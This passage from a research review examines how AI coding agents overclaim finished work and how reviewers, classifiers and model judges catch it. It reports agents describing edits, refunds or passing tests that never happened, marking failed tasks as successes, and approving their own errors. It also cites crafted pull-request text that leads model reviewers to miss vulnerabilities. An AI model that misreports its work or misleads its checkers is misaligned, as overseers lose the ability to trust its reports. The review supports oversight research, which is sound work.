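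*Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) found that AI-written comments significantly affected how closely programmers' own solutions followed the AI's code, whatever their expertise. The experiment measured adoption, not whether the code was correct. Comments don't change what code does, so programmers who use them to decide whether to adopt code aren't judging how it behaves.

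More explanation doesn't always increase trust. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) gave 34 participants automated reviews with three levels of explanation, and found signs that more detail made them question the AI's recommendation more often. Those explanations came from an AI reviewing the code, so the effect may be different when an agent explains why the reader should accept its own edit.

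Text around the code can mislead model reviewers too. According to *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026), carefully written pull request text can lead them to miss known vulnerabilities, which they detect once the text is removed. These were deliberate attacks, so an ordinary agent's description will presumably do less damage. A simple remedy is for the reviewer, human or model, to read the diff before the reasons, as RETRACE's backward path does with the issue.

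A justification would be more useful for catching unfinished work if it covered the whole job as well as each edit. *Abductive Vibe Coding (Extended Abstract)* (2026) proposes turning an agent's rationale into a checklist of claims for the user to check. In its example, an agent claims that a program's written explanations never speculate or accuse anyone. The method splits this into two claims: that a certain list contains every phrase the program can print, and that no phrase on the list is speculative or accusatory. The same split works for the invoice change:

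```
Claim: every caller passes a currency
  1. These are all the callers.
     Evidence: the search command, the folders it covered, its output
  2. Each of them passes a currency.
     Evidence: the current line of code for each caller
```

If the agent's search found all twelve callers, the second item shows the four old calls. If the agent searched only one folder, the first item shows that, and the user can rerun the search on the whole project. The proposal includes no measurements, so nobody knows yet whether agents would fill in such a list honestly or whether users would check it.

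## How do human reviewers catch overclaims, and do smaller changes help them?

A reviewer of an agent's pull request usually sees a description and a diff, but not the trajectory. The quickest check is to compare the description with the diff. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for mismatches between the two in 23,247 pull requests that five coding agents opened in popular open-source projects.

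### Descriptions that do not match the code

Nobody could read that many pull requests by hand, so a program gave each one a score between 0 and 1, based on three signals:

- Scope: does the length of the description suit the amount of code changed?
- File types: if the description mentions tests or documentation, did the agent change any such files?
- Task type: does the wording fit the pull request's label, such as "bug fix"?

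score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

File types get the most weight because they give the most concrete evidence. The program flags any pull request that scores below 0.61. A zero for file types is enough to trigger a flag, because full marks on the other two signals add up to only 0.6. A zero for scope or task type alone isn't enough.

The program flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. To check the program's accuracy, two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand. Of those the program had flagged, 74.2% were clear mismatches (precision), and it had flagged 54.8% of the clear mismatches (recall).

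The 1.7% is not a rate of overclaiming. For one thing, the program misses a lot. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged 31 of the 600 and was right about 23, while 19 clear mismatches went unflagged. If it missed mismatches at the same rate in the full collection, about 4.6% of the descriptions would be clear mismatches. (This is a rough figure, because the researchers chose the 600 to cover a range of agents, tasks and scores, not as a simple random sample.)

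More importantly, the score doesn't measure whether any claim is true. Suppose the agent updates eight of twelve callers in its invoice change and writes "All callers updated". The description is short, the change is small, and the agent edited the kind of file it implied, so the pull request would probably pass. Even a human annotator might call it "partially aligned", which counts as aligned in the 1.7% figure. The program also can't check a statement such as "all tests pass", because the diff doesn't show what the agent ran. Some of the mismatches it does catch are underclaims, in which the agent changed more than it described.

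Gong and colleagues sorted 432 partial or clear mismatches by hand. In 45.4% of them, the agent described changes that it hadn't made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% had placeholder or boilerplate text. These percentages cover only the mismatches they found, many of which the program had flagged, so they don't show how common each problem is among all pull requests.

Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. These pooled figures are misleading because the agents differ so much. GitHub Copilot accounts for more than half of the flags, and projects accepted almost none of its flagged pull requests.

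| Agent | Flagged | Accepted, if flagged | Accepted, if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 of 2,675 | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| The other four agents together | 172 of 20,572 | 62% | 82% |
| All five | 406 of 23,247 | 28.3% | 80.0% |

Without Copilot, the gap shrinks to about 20 points. A regression that accounted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change still linked flagged descriptions to lower acceptance. But this doesn't show that reviewers noticed the mismatch, because a project will close a pull request that describes a fix but contains no code, whatever the description says. Flagged pull requests also received slightly fewer reviews and comments, so there's little sign that reviewers challenged the descriptions.

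Flagged pull requests that were merged took an average of 55.8 hours to get through, compared with 16.0 for unflagged ones. Gong and colleagues describe the difference as about 40 hours wasted per pull request, but this is waiting time rather than work. A few very slow cases also seem to account for much of the difference. The paper's breakdown by agent leaves out three of the 115 merged pull requests that were flagged, and the other 112 average about 34 hours.

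The paper recommends three quick checks for reviewers:

1. Make sure the diff isn't empty.
2. Ask whether the description is too brief for the amount of code changed.
3. Look for template markers, such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) or "I'm starting to work on it".

These take seconds and should catch pull requests that an agent opened and never finished. The invoice change would pass all three.

### Four questions for one claim

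To catch the four missing callers, a reviewer has to check the claim itself. Yang and colleagues pair each category in their taxonomy of false claims with a question to ask before accepting the work. For a claim that something is finished, these come down to four questions: what outcome is claimed, in which artifact and revision, under which conditions, and what record supports it.

Suppose the agent's pull request says, "All callers updated; tests pass", and its latest commit is `4f2a91c`. The reviewer also has the trajectory.

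| Question | What the reviewer does | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcome does the claim promise? | Restates it as "every call to `send_invoice` passes a currency" and searches the whole project | Twelve calls, of which four use the old form |
| Which artifact and revision does the evidence concern? | Compares the commit the tests ran on with the latest commit in the pull request | The same commit |
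| Under which conditions did anyone check it? | Looks up which calls the tests run | None of the four old calls |
| What record supports it? | Opens the agent's search command and the full test output | The tests passed, but the search covered only two folders |

One command answers the outcome question for the right revision:

```
git grep -n "send_invoice(" 4f2a91c
```

It lists every line in that commit that contains the function's name and an opening bracket. Here, those lines are the definition and twelve calls, though the search would miss a call made through another name. The reviewer can replace the claim with a true one: "Eight of the twelve callers are updated. The tests pass on `4f2a91c` but don't run the other four." Yang and colleagues recommend corrections like this, which keep the claims that the records support and state what work remains.

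Asking the artifact question turned up nothing in this example, but in other cases it's the question that matters. One user in Yang and colleagues' collection wanted a card on a web page to show the reason for an error. The agent edited a similar-looking list on the settings page, then reported that the reason would appear in the card. The agent had made an edit and the code probably looked fine, so a reviewer had to ask which part of the interface the code belonged to.

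The conditions question would have helped with a database job in the same collection. The user wanted the same indexes (structures that speed up searches) on new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests passed, and the agent reported, "All tasks complete." But the tests hadn't covered tables that already had a key made of several columns, and for those tables the agent's code stopped before making sure the indexes existed.

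If the agent explains why something failed, the reviewer should ask which observation rules out the other possible causes.

Nobody can do all this for every sentence in every report. Yang and colleagues suggest routinely asking the questions during review, because false claims are too common to check only when something looks suspicious. They also suggest spending the most effort on claims that decide what gets merged or deployed. They haven't tested whether reviewers who use the questions make better decisions. A reviewer who has only the pull request can answer the outcome question, but needs the trajectory or a test log to answer the question about the record.

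The outcome question is also easy to skip because a diff shows only what changed, so the four old calls don't appear in it. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) found that 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests named something that already existed elsewhere in the project. In one, the reviewer suggested that the documentation highlight a different function, defined in a file the agent hadn't touched. The true share is probably higher, because the program that counted these comments misses many of them. But many such comments suggest a function to reuse or a convention to follow, so the share that identifies unfinished work could be much smaller.

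### When maintainers read code that passed

Reviewers who know a project well reject a lot of work that passes its tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. The patches addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, the set of bug reports that many of the experiments above used. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

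The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the same projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. A rejection therefore doesn't always mean that something is seriously wrong. To adjust for this, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model has an adjusted score of 50% if maintainers would merge 34% of its patches.

After that adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The share of tasks solved was 24 percentage points lower by their standard than by the tests, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment. The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human patches, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 81%.

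Failing tests were much better evidence than passing ones. The maintainers also looked at 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to fix the problem. Only the last would clearly make "the bug is fixed" an overclaim, because a patch with clumsy code can still fix the bug. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that basic functional errors accounted for "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections.

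So the share of "done" reports that are true depends on what the user takes "done" to mean. The agent in the earlier example passes the tests in 70 of 100 runs and says "done" in 94. If "done" means that the tests pass, about 74% of those reports are true. If it means that the code is ready to merge, and maintainers would reject half of the 70, only 35 of the 94 are true, or about 37%.

The maintainers in METR's study judged only the agents' patches, so the study doesn't measure q, the rate of false claims in agents' reports. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Unlike human contributors, the agents couldn't respond to comments. METR also expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems.

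### What busy reviewers do instead

Maintainers who are paid to review patches may read them more closely than a developer who has to get through several a day. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. Some were very thorough. One said, "I read every single line." But the developers also described four shortcuts:

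- They check the agent's plan and assume that the agent followed it.
- They treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct.
- They glance over outputs, explanations and change summaries for anything odd.
- They trust the agent when they don't know the subject themselves.

Oota and colleagues found that agents often don't follow their plans, so checking the plan is risky. METR's results show that a pass can prove very little.

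Reviewers who skim an agent's summaries can easily miss an overclaim, because they can end up comparing one part of the agent's account with another. One developer, for example, described reading the agent's reasoning and closing summary and seeing that "it did the right thing based on what it said".

Reading every line doesn't always help either. Another developer, who hadn't known Go a month earlier, shipped a feature in it and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." A reviewer with so little experience can check that the code looks plausible, but will struggle to spot a subtle error. Some developers run the same request through two agents and trust the answer more if the agents agree, although both could make the same mistake.

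Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because agents produce more than anyone can inspect in full. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviews can show that experienced people use these shortcuts, but not how often they use them or how many false claims they miss.

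Records from GitHub also suggest that many agent pull requests get little scrutiny. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) describes a set in which 57.7% of merges happened within six minutes of the pull request's creation. Merged pull requests that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. The records don't show whether a person or a bot did the merging, and some developers may have checked the work before the agent opened the pull request. Still, a merge alone is weak evidence that anyone verified the description.

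The developers split work into small tasks that they could test separately, which might make checking easier. This kept each change to a few files and functions. Several of them complained that they have to review the code again whenever the agent fixes something, because it may have changed other things too. Small tasks helped with this because reviewing forty lines again takes much less time than reviewing four hundred.

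### One pull request or two

The best direct test of whether splitting a change helps reviewers predates coding agents. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019), di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues asked 12 professional developers and 16 graduate students to review a change to a small arcade game written in Java. The change was about 100 lines long, spread over seven files, and combined two unrelated tasks, adding behaviour for one of the game's enemies and reorganising some existing code. The researchers had planted three defects in it.

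Half of the reviewers got all the code in one pull request, while the other half got the same code split into two pull requests, one for each purpose. The researchers assigned reviewers to the groups at random, after balancing for experience and knowledge of the game.

| | One pull request (14 reviewers) | Two pull requests (14 reviewers) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
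| Issues reported wrongly | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Improvements suggested | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes | 0.66 |

(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect.)

Splitting the change into two pull requests reduced false alarms, but reviewers found no more of the real defects. They also took about as long and understood the purpose of the change equally well. Screen recordings suggest that false alarms fell because reviewers of the split change more often opened related files to see how the changed code fitted in. One reviewer of the unsplit change wrongly complained that only a single class used a certain method.

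The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect on the number of defects found. Di Biase and colleagues don't give a power calculation, but we can make a rough one from the spread of their results. With 14 reviewers in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.8 defects per reviewer or more. Reviewers with one pull request found 1.4 on average, so splitting would have had to increase that by more than half. The 95% interval for the actual difference runs from about 0.8 fewer defects found per reviewer to about 0.4 more, so the data would fit either an increase of a quarter or a considerable decrease.

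The result on false alarms is fragile too. It is based on seven comments, and the researchers ran several tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, so one p-value of 0.03 wouldn't be very surprising even if there were no real effect.

Both groups missed more than half of the defects, which may be the more useful finding. Reviewers missed 22 of 42 with one pull request and 25 of 42 with two. If these results are typical, a human reading the diff has a false-pass rate b of 50% to 60% for a single defect, much worse than the 20% in the earlier retry calculation. They may not be typical, since the reviewers had never maintained the game and one planted defect was so hard that only one person found it. But anyone who reviews an agent's change to an unfamiliar module is in a similar position.

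The experiment also didn't involve any overclaims. The descriptions contained only a title, so reviewers had no claims to compare with the code, and the planted defects were in the code they were reading. A forgotten caller is outside that code, and splitting might make it easier to miss, because a pull request titled "Pass a currency in billing" can be true and still give reviewers no reason to look at refunds. The extra searching that di Biase and colleagues observed might instead lead reviewers to it. None of the available studies tested this with agents' pull requests and known false claims.

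### Small changes get merged more often

Evidence from real agent pull requests is mostly about whether projects merge them. Farrag's review of earlier work describes two such studies from 2026. Ehsani and colleagues found that projects merge larger agent changes less often, and Destefanis and colleagues found the same pattern for every agent they studied.

Large changes often come from harder tasks, which agents are more likely to get wrong however they divide the work into pull requests. Projects also differ in how large their changes are and how readily they merge them, and this alone can produce the pattern. The pattern therefore doesn't show that agents should open smaller pull requests.

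Suppose one project merges 90% of agent pull requests and another merges 50%, regardless of size. The first receives 80 small pull requests and 20 large ones, and the second receives 20 small and 80 large. Together they merge 82% of the small pull requests and 58% of the large ones. The combined merge rate is 24 points lower for large pull requests, even though size made no difference within either project.

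*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) uses a method that avoids this problem. It asks whether a merged agent pull request needed a verified fix within 30 days, and compares merges only within the same project:

log-odds of a later fix = α + β log₁₀(1 + signal) + γ log₁₀(1 + files)

The signal is something known at the time of the merge, such as how long the review took. Each project has its own α, which accounts for differences between projects in how common fixes are, and γ captures the effect of the number of files. A later fix is a better outcome to study than a merge because it can reveal errors that the reviewer missed. Comparing merges within a project still doesn't remove the difference in difficulty between small and large tasks.

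The pattern also varies by coding agent. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), the size of the change and its commits best predict merging for Copilot, while review and discussion best predict it for Devin. Each additional commit was associated with about twice the likelihood of merging for Copilot but slightly lower odds for Devin. If smaller pull requests simply made review easier, the results for the two agents should be more alike.

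Small pull requests don't seem to come with better checks either. *VeeReview* (2026) measured how often the building work in agents' pull requests had matching verification. Across five size bands, the share ranged from 13.3% to 38.0%, rising with size until the largest band, where it fell. Part of the rise is because small changes often contain nothing that needs matching verification. The measure didn't apply to 52.9% of single-file pull requests, compared with 14.9% of those that changed 5 to 19 files. The largest band is unreliable because more of its data were cut off.

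A more basic limitation of all these merging studies is that a project can merge a small pull request quickly either because the reviewer checked it easily or because it looked too small to be worth checking. In the second case, a smaller change would help an overclaim get through.

### Bloomberg's hundred-line limit

Some teams now enforce small changes. *Pomona* (Williams, Evripiotis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that makes minor improvements to code at Bloomberg. The agent keeps a prioritised backlog of tasks and opens one small pull request for the task at the top.

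In a three-month trial with one team, the agent opened 39 pull requests and the team merged 32 of them (82.1%). Half were closed within about two and a quarter hours. Of the seven rejected, four were duplicates, two had formatting the team didn't want, and one had no stated reason. Reviewers merged 25 of the 32 with no interaction beyond the required approval.

Williams and colleagues had told the agent to aim for changes of about 10 lines. The median change was 37 lines and the longest was 168, because the agent sometimes ignored the limit when the work was repetitive. After the trial, the team raised the limit to 100 lines and added an automatic check that rejects anything longer. As with ECLoop and EviACT, the instruction only partly worked and an enforced rule was needed.

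The trial doesn't show that the small size caused the high merge rate, because it had no comparison group with larger pull requests and the tasks were easy. Two thirds of them fixed violations of an automatic style checker's rules. The team also merged more than half of the nine changes over 100 lines within the same business day, because most of these applied one simple rule throughout a file or folder. A ten-line change to how a program handles currencies could take longer to review. Williams and colleagues say they need a better measure of review effort than the number of lines. They didn't check whether the 25 pull requests that went through without comment contained errors or false descriptions.

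The backlog may do more than the size limit to make agents open about unfinished work. When a task is too large for one pull request, the agent has to split it and add the rest to the backlog, a file stored with the code. For the invoice change, it could update the five calls in billing and add an entry such as "Pass a currency in checkout: 3 calls". The reviewer would see the new entry in the same diff as the edits, even if the description didn't mention the unfinished work.

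The backlog can only list work the agent has identified, though, so someone still has to search the whole project for old calls after the last pull request is merged.

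## How well can other models catch overclaims?

Few developers have time to read an agent's trajectory. A language model can read one in seconds, but this helps less the more often the model accepts false claims. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) asked five models to judge whether agents had completed their tasks. None did much better than chance at telling false reports of success from true ones.

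### Refunds that never happened

The agents' runs came from two public benchmarks. In tau2-bench, agents handle customer requests for an airline, a shop and a phone company. In AppWorld, coding agents operate simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. Both benchmarks check the system's final state, so an agent that says it has refunded $686 fails if the database contains no refund.

Advani calls a failed run that the agent reports as successful a "false success". The share of failed runs that are false successes is close to the false-claim rate q. A program sorted the 1,730 failed tau2-bench runs by the wording of the agent's last message. It classed 616 (35.6%) as false successes, based on phrases such as "has been processed", and 753 (43.5%) as honest failures. The other 361 were unclear. The false-success share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's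 reasoning text tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

AppWorld agents end a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so these figures don't depend on how an agent words its claim. Advani excluded two of the four agent programs because they always wrote "success" when they finished, and also excluded runs that stopped without writing either. Agents had marked 1,425 of the 1,879 remaining failures (75.8%) as successes, and the share ranged from 67% to 89% across models. The other two programs also reported 589 real successes, so only 29% of their "success" reports were true. The models were old, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and newer agents presumably complete more of these tasks.

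False successes were much rarer in tau2-bench's phone-company tasks, at 15 of 442 failures (3%). In these tasks, the simulated customer can also operate the phone and see whether the fix worked. This may discourage false claims, but no other set of tasks had that feature, and the phone-company tasks differed from the others in other ways too.

### Judges that trust the tone

Advani tested the judges on 295 tau2-bench runs and scored them by AUROC. AUROC here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

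Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best result, 0.64, when it read the run without the agent's last message. It scored 0.63 when it had the whole run and the benchmark's list of expected actions. Checklists and instructions to go through the run step by step didn't help much either.

Advani argues that judges treat confident language as evidence of success. Three judges rated how likely each run was to have failed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their ratings were 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for failed runs that admitted failure than for runs with confident closings. In another test, GPT-4o rewrote admissions of failure as confident announcements of success and left the rest of each run unchanged. Two judges each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases.

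Tone can't be the whole explanation, though. Three quarters of the verdicts stayed the same after the rewriting, and removing the last message raised Sonnet's score only from 0.58 to 0.64. The judges apparently also had trouble working out from the actions whether the task had succeeded.

The paper also reports that judges failed on AppWorld, with a best AUROC of 0.54, but that result is much weaker evidence. The test compared runs where the agent falsely claimed success with runs where it admitted failure. Both kinds of run had failed, so even a perfect judge of task success could not separate them and would score about 0.5.

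### Counting words

A much simpler method did better on tau2-bench. Advani trained three classifiers on labelled runs to separate false successes from real ones. Two use only the frequencies of words and word pairs. The third, a small neural network, did no better than the other two.

| What differed between training and test runs | AUROC of the three classifiers |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (random split) | 0.91–0.94 |
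| The model behind the agent | 0.90–0.91 |
| The tasks | 0.83–0.85 |
| The business (airline to shop, or the reverse) | 0.66–0.70 |

The classifiers transferred well to new models but poorly to a new business, where they scored about as well as the best judge. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new business, the simplest classifier recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83. The tau2-bench classifiers can't be used on AppWorld, because the AppWorld classifiers read sequences of commands instead of text.

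Classifiers may have done well on tau2-bench partly because of how Advani defined the labels. A false success had to contain a phrase such as "has been processed", but a real success didn't have to, so a classifier could score well by learning to spot those phrases. Two checks suggest that the classifiers learned more than that. Removing the 30 most useful words and phrases barely changed the result, and a classifier that never saw the last message still scored 0.92.

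The AppWorld classifiers scored 0.95, but they were trained and tested only on failed runs. They predicted whether the agent had written "success" or "fail", which anyone can look up. The score doesn't show that they could tell false successes from real ones.

Advani suggests having a classifier choose runs for a person to review. When it flagged 10% of tau2-bench runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms. The best judge caught 13% at the same flag rate, but the two figures aren't comparable because the judge's test seems to have had a much larger share of false successes. The precision and recall that Advani reports imply a share of about 45%, compared with about 7% in the classifier's test. If 45 of 100 runs are false successes, a judge that flags only ten can catch at most 22% of them. AUROC doesn't depend on these proportions, so the classifiers'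 lead on that measure is more credible.

Word counts are unlikely to help with the invoice change, because "All callers updated" contains the same words whether the agent updated twelve callers or eight.

### One claim at a time

A judge that gives one verdict on a whole run has to weigh everything in it at once. The alternative is claim decomposition, which means splitting the report into single claims and checking each one separately, however the agent did the work. FaithDetector, the detector that Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, works like this:

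1. It reads the whole report and picks out the checkable claims.
2. It compares each claim with the trajectory up to that point. The four categories of false claim described earlier tell it what to look for, such as whether a test result belongs to the right version of the code.
3. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, and gives the relevant excerpts and a reason.

The report "All callers updated; tests pass" contains two claims. If the agent's trajectory shows a search that found twelve calls, edits to only eight of them, and a passing test run, the detector should reject the first claim and accept the second. The reviewer then knows which claim to investigate.

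Yang and colleagues compared FaithDetector with a plain prompt to the same model: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They gave both methods access to the report and the trajectory, and tested them on the 2,356 SWE-chat claims mentioned earlier.

| | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims that it flagged (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
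| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

(F1 combines precision and recall into one score, and macro-F1 averages the scores for faithful and unfaithful claims.)

About 20.5% of the claims were unfaithful. At that base rate, a reviewer who runs the detector on 100 claims would see the following on average:

| Out of 100 claims | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful and flagged | 17.9 | 12.3 |
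| Unfaithful but missed | 2.7 | 8.3 |
| Faithful but flagged | 1.8 | 3.3 |

A detector's flags are less often correct when unfaithful claims are rarer. If only 5 claims in 100 were unfaithful, FaithDetector would flag about 4 of them along with 2 faithful ones, so a third of its flags would be false alarms.

In one case, FaithDetector caught a report that described a list with "infinite scroll", in which more items load as the user scrolls down. In the saved code, the user had to click a "Load more" button. The plain prompt found nothing clearly wrong in that part of the report. In another case, FaithDetector wrongly flagged a claim that the command `npm install` had generated `package-lock.json`, because the agent hadn't confirmed afterwards that the file was there. The annotators accepted the claim. The file didn't exist before the command, which succeeded and normally creates that file.

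A detector like this can raise report reliability R without changing the agent. For the earlier agent with p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, about 74% of "done" reports are true. If the user sets aside every "done" report that FaithDetector flags, about 96% of the remaining ones are true, compared with 87% if the plain prompt is used to flag them. The calculation assumes that the detector is as accurate on claims of completion as on claims in general, which the published results don't show.

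The plain prompt also did much better than Advani's judges. For a method that gives only yes-or-no verdicts, AUROC is the average of the share of unfaithful claims it flags and the share of faithful claims it leaves alone. It is about 0.78 for the plain prompt and 0.92 for FaithDetector, compared with Advani's 0.64. The tasks differed, so the comparison with Advani is loose, but splitting reports into claims can't explain why the plain prompt did better. A newer model and a more specific question probably help too.

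All the test reports came from SWE-chat, so the dataset's limits described earlier apply here too. The test also excluded claims that the records couldn't settle, which a reviewer would still have to deal with. Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector and that the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the four categories.

Checking a report claim by claim also misses omissions, because a report that never mentions the four old calls can consist entirely of true claims. To catch omissions, the checker has to start from the user's request.

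### Deciding what counts as evidence

A checker can be too lenient if it decides what evidence is good enough only after seeing what is available. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) proposes finalizing the list of claims before any check runs, so that the evidence can't influence which claims get evaluated. A program turns each recorded command and its result into a claim about what happened, and a model adds the report's other statements. Each check also specifies whether the record is enough to settle it or the checker has to examine the delivered work. For the misdirected push described earlier, the record would be enough to check "I pushed the changes", but the checker would have to examine the pull request to verify that "the changes are in the pull request".

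*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) requires each claim to include a pointer to its source. A program compares exact values directly, and a separate model call handles claims that need interpretation. That call sees only the claim and the passage it cites, so a confident summary elsewhere in the run can't influence it. The system rejects any claim whose source can't be retrieved. In the paper's example, it rejects a claim that the agent had emailed a report for this reason.

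*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool meant to help people quickly find the evidence for an agent's claims so they can check it themselves. The tool runs alongside a Codex session and links each claim to the commands, files and tests behind it. It maps the session in three layers. A program first copies the messages, commands and outputs into an ordered record. A language model then groups related entries, such as a command and its output, and combines those groups into phases such as "inspect" or "validate". The model also adds labelled links between them, such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports".

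For the invoice change, part of the map might look like this (a constructed example):

```
claim: "All callers updated; tests pass"
  <- supports -- test run: exit code 0
  <- supports -- patch: 8 calls changed
                   <- informs -- search: billing/ and checkout/ only
```

A reviewer who follows the links back from the claim reaches the search and can see that it covered only two folders.

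In one of the paper's two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks. The function finds a shortest path that visits given points in order. After the first version passed its tests, the agent checked how similar functions treat missing points, added a safeguard and wrote another test. The final report mentioned one passing test run, but the map showed which test covered which behaviour.

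Kim and colleagues don't measure whether the map helps reviewers find more errors or find them faster. The tool copies the record using ordinary parsing, but the groups and links are a model's interpretation and may be incomplete or wrong. If the model links a passing test to a claim the test doesn't cover, the map could make an overclaim look well supported. The tool therefore lets reviewers open the original record with one click.

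### Multiplying the parts

Claim decomposition can also produce a probability that the task is done. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, start with the claim "the agent accomplished its task" and have a model split it into subclaims that must all hold. The model can split these again, up to five levels deep. It then attaches evidence from the trajectory to each of the smallest claims and marks whether that evidence supports the claim, undermines it or leaves it unverified. A separate call estimates the probability that each of these claims is true, and a program multiplies the estimates:

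P(task done) ≈ c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

If six claims each have a 95% chance of being true, multiplying those probabilities gives about a 74% chance that all six are true. The method needs only one finished run and no labelled examples, and costs 4 to 7 cents per run.

King and colleagues compared this method with directly asking the same model, Qwen-3.8 27B, how likely the run was to have succeeded. They measured calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated confidence and the actual success rate. If 70% of the runs rated at 90% succeed, the gap for those runs is 0.20. They also measured AUROC, which here is the probability that a successful run gets a higher rating than a failed one. Each cell gives the result for the direct question, then for the split claims.

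| Benchmark | Runs that succeeded | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (bug reports) | 73% | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.66 → 0.57 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (office workflows) | 39% | 0.49 → 0.13 | 0.60 → 0.62 |
| SkillsBench (long tasks) | 49% | 0.41 → 0.11 | 0.65 → 0.65 |

Splitting made the probabilities more realistic, but it didn't make the method better at picking out failed runs, and on bug reports the method got worse at this. Results were similar on runs by Claude Code, where the calibration error fell from 0.19 to 0.11 but AUROC also fell, from 0.64 to 0.54.

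Good calibration alone is easy to achieve. A user who knew that 73% of the SWE-bench runs had succeeded could give every run a 73% chance of success. The average squared error would be about 0.20, the same as for the split claims, but the user still wouldn't know which runs to check. King and colleagues' method isn't given the success rate, so its calibration is more useful than this comparison suggests, but the method offers little help in choosing which "done" reports to believe.

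### Where independence breaks

Multiplying is correct only if the subclaims are independent, given what the trajectory shows. Suppose the checker gives an 80% chance to "every caller passes a currency" and 80% to "no call will crash because an argument is missing". The product is 64%. But the doubt behind both is the same, namely whether the agent found every caller. If they stand or fall together, the right answer is 80%. Without knowing how the claims are related, we can say only that

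max(0, Σcᵢ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all m claims hold) ≤ the smallest cᵢ

For these two claims, the range is 60% to 80%. It widens quickly with more claims. If ten claims each have a 90% chance of holding, the probability that they all hold could be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

King and colleagues used three models to check how well the splits met their assumptions. On SWE-bench Verified, between 9% and 19% of the sampled pairs of sibling claims overlapped or contradicted each other, depending on which model built the graph and which judged it. Multiplying the estimates for overlapping claims tends to count the same doubt twice, which makes the combined estimate too low.

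A missing subclaim is a more serious problem for catching overclaims, because every listed claim can be true while the task is unfinished. When Qwen split the claims, the subclaims fully covered the claim above them in an average of 67% to 82% of checks. GPT-5.6 Sol's subclaims did so in 92% to 99%, but its final probabilities were less well calibrated than Qwen's (0.16 compared with 0.09, where lower is better).

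So calibration probably improved more because multiplying lowers overconfident estimates than because the logic is sound. A test on a separate set of coding tasks supports this. Averaging the same estimates instead of multiplying them raised the calibration error from 0.11 to 0.25 but hardly changed AUROC.

Low estimates can also come from missing evidence. In one office task, the system rejected an agent's first attempt because the agent had used an invalid status. The agent corrected the status and completed the task, but the checking model recorded only the rejection. It gave the claim about following policy a 10% chance of being true, which brought the estimate for the whole task down to 8%. A user could find the mistake by looking up the claim rated 10% and reading the steps after the rejection.

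### When the reviewer shares the author's mistakes

*Articulate but Wrong* (2026) measured how often models approve their own mistakes after rewriting old code in a modern style. A test program found 262 rewrites that had changed what the code did, and the researchers asked the model behind each one whether the behaviour was the same. In 83 cases (31.7%), the model wrongly said it was. The largest group was 207 rewrites with errors in how the code handled numbers, and models approved 75 of them.

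Models varied widely around the average. Five approved almost none of their own errors, and the other five approved between 20% and 100%. Models that made fewer errors didn't always catch more of them. One model changed the code's behaviour in 65% of its rewrites and caught every case, while another changed it in 42% and caught none. A model that rejects every rewrite would also catch every error, so the low approval rates mean little without a count of false alarms.

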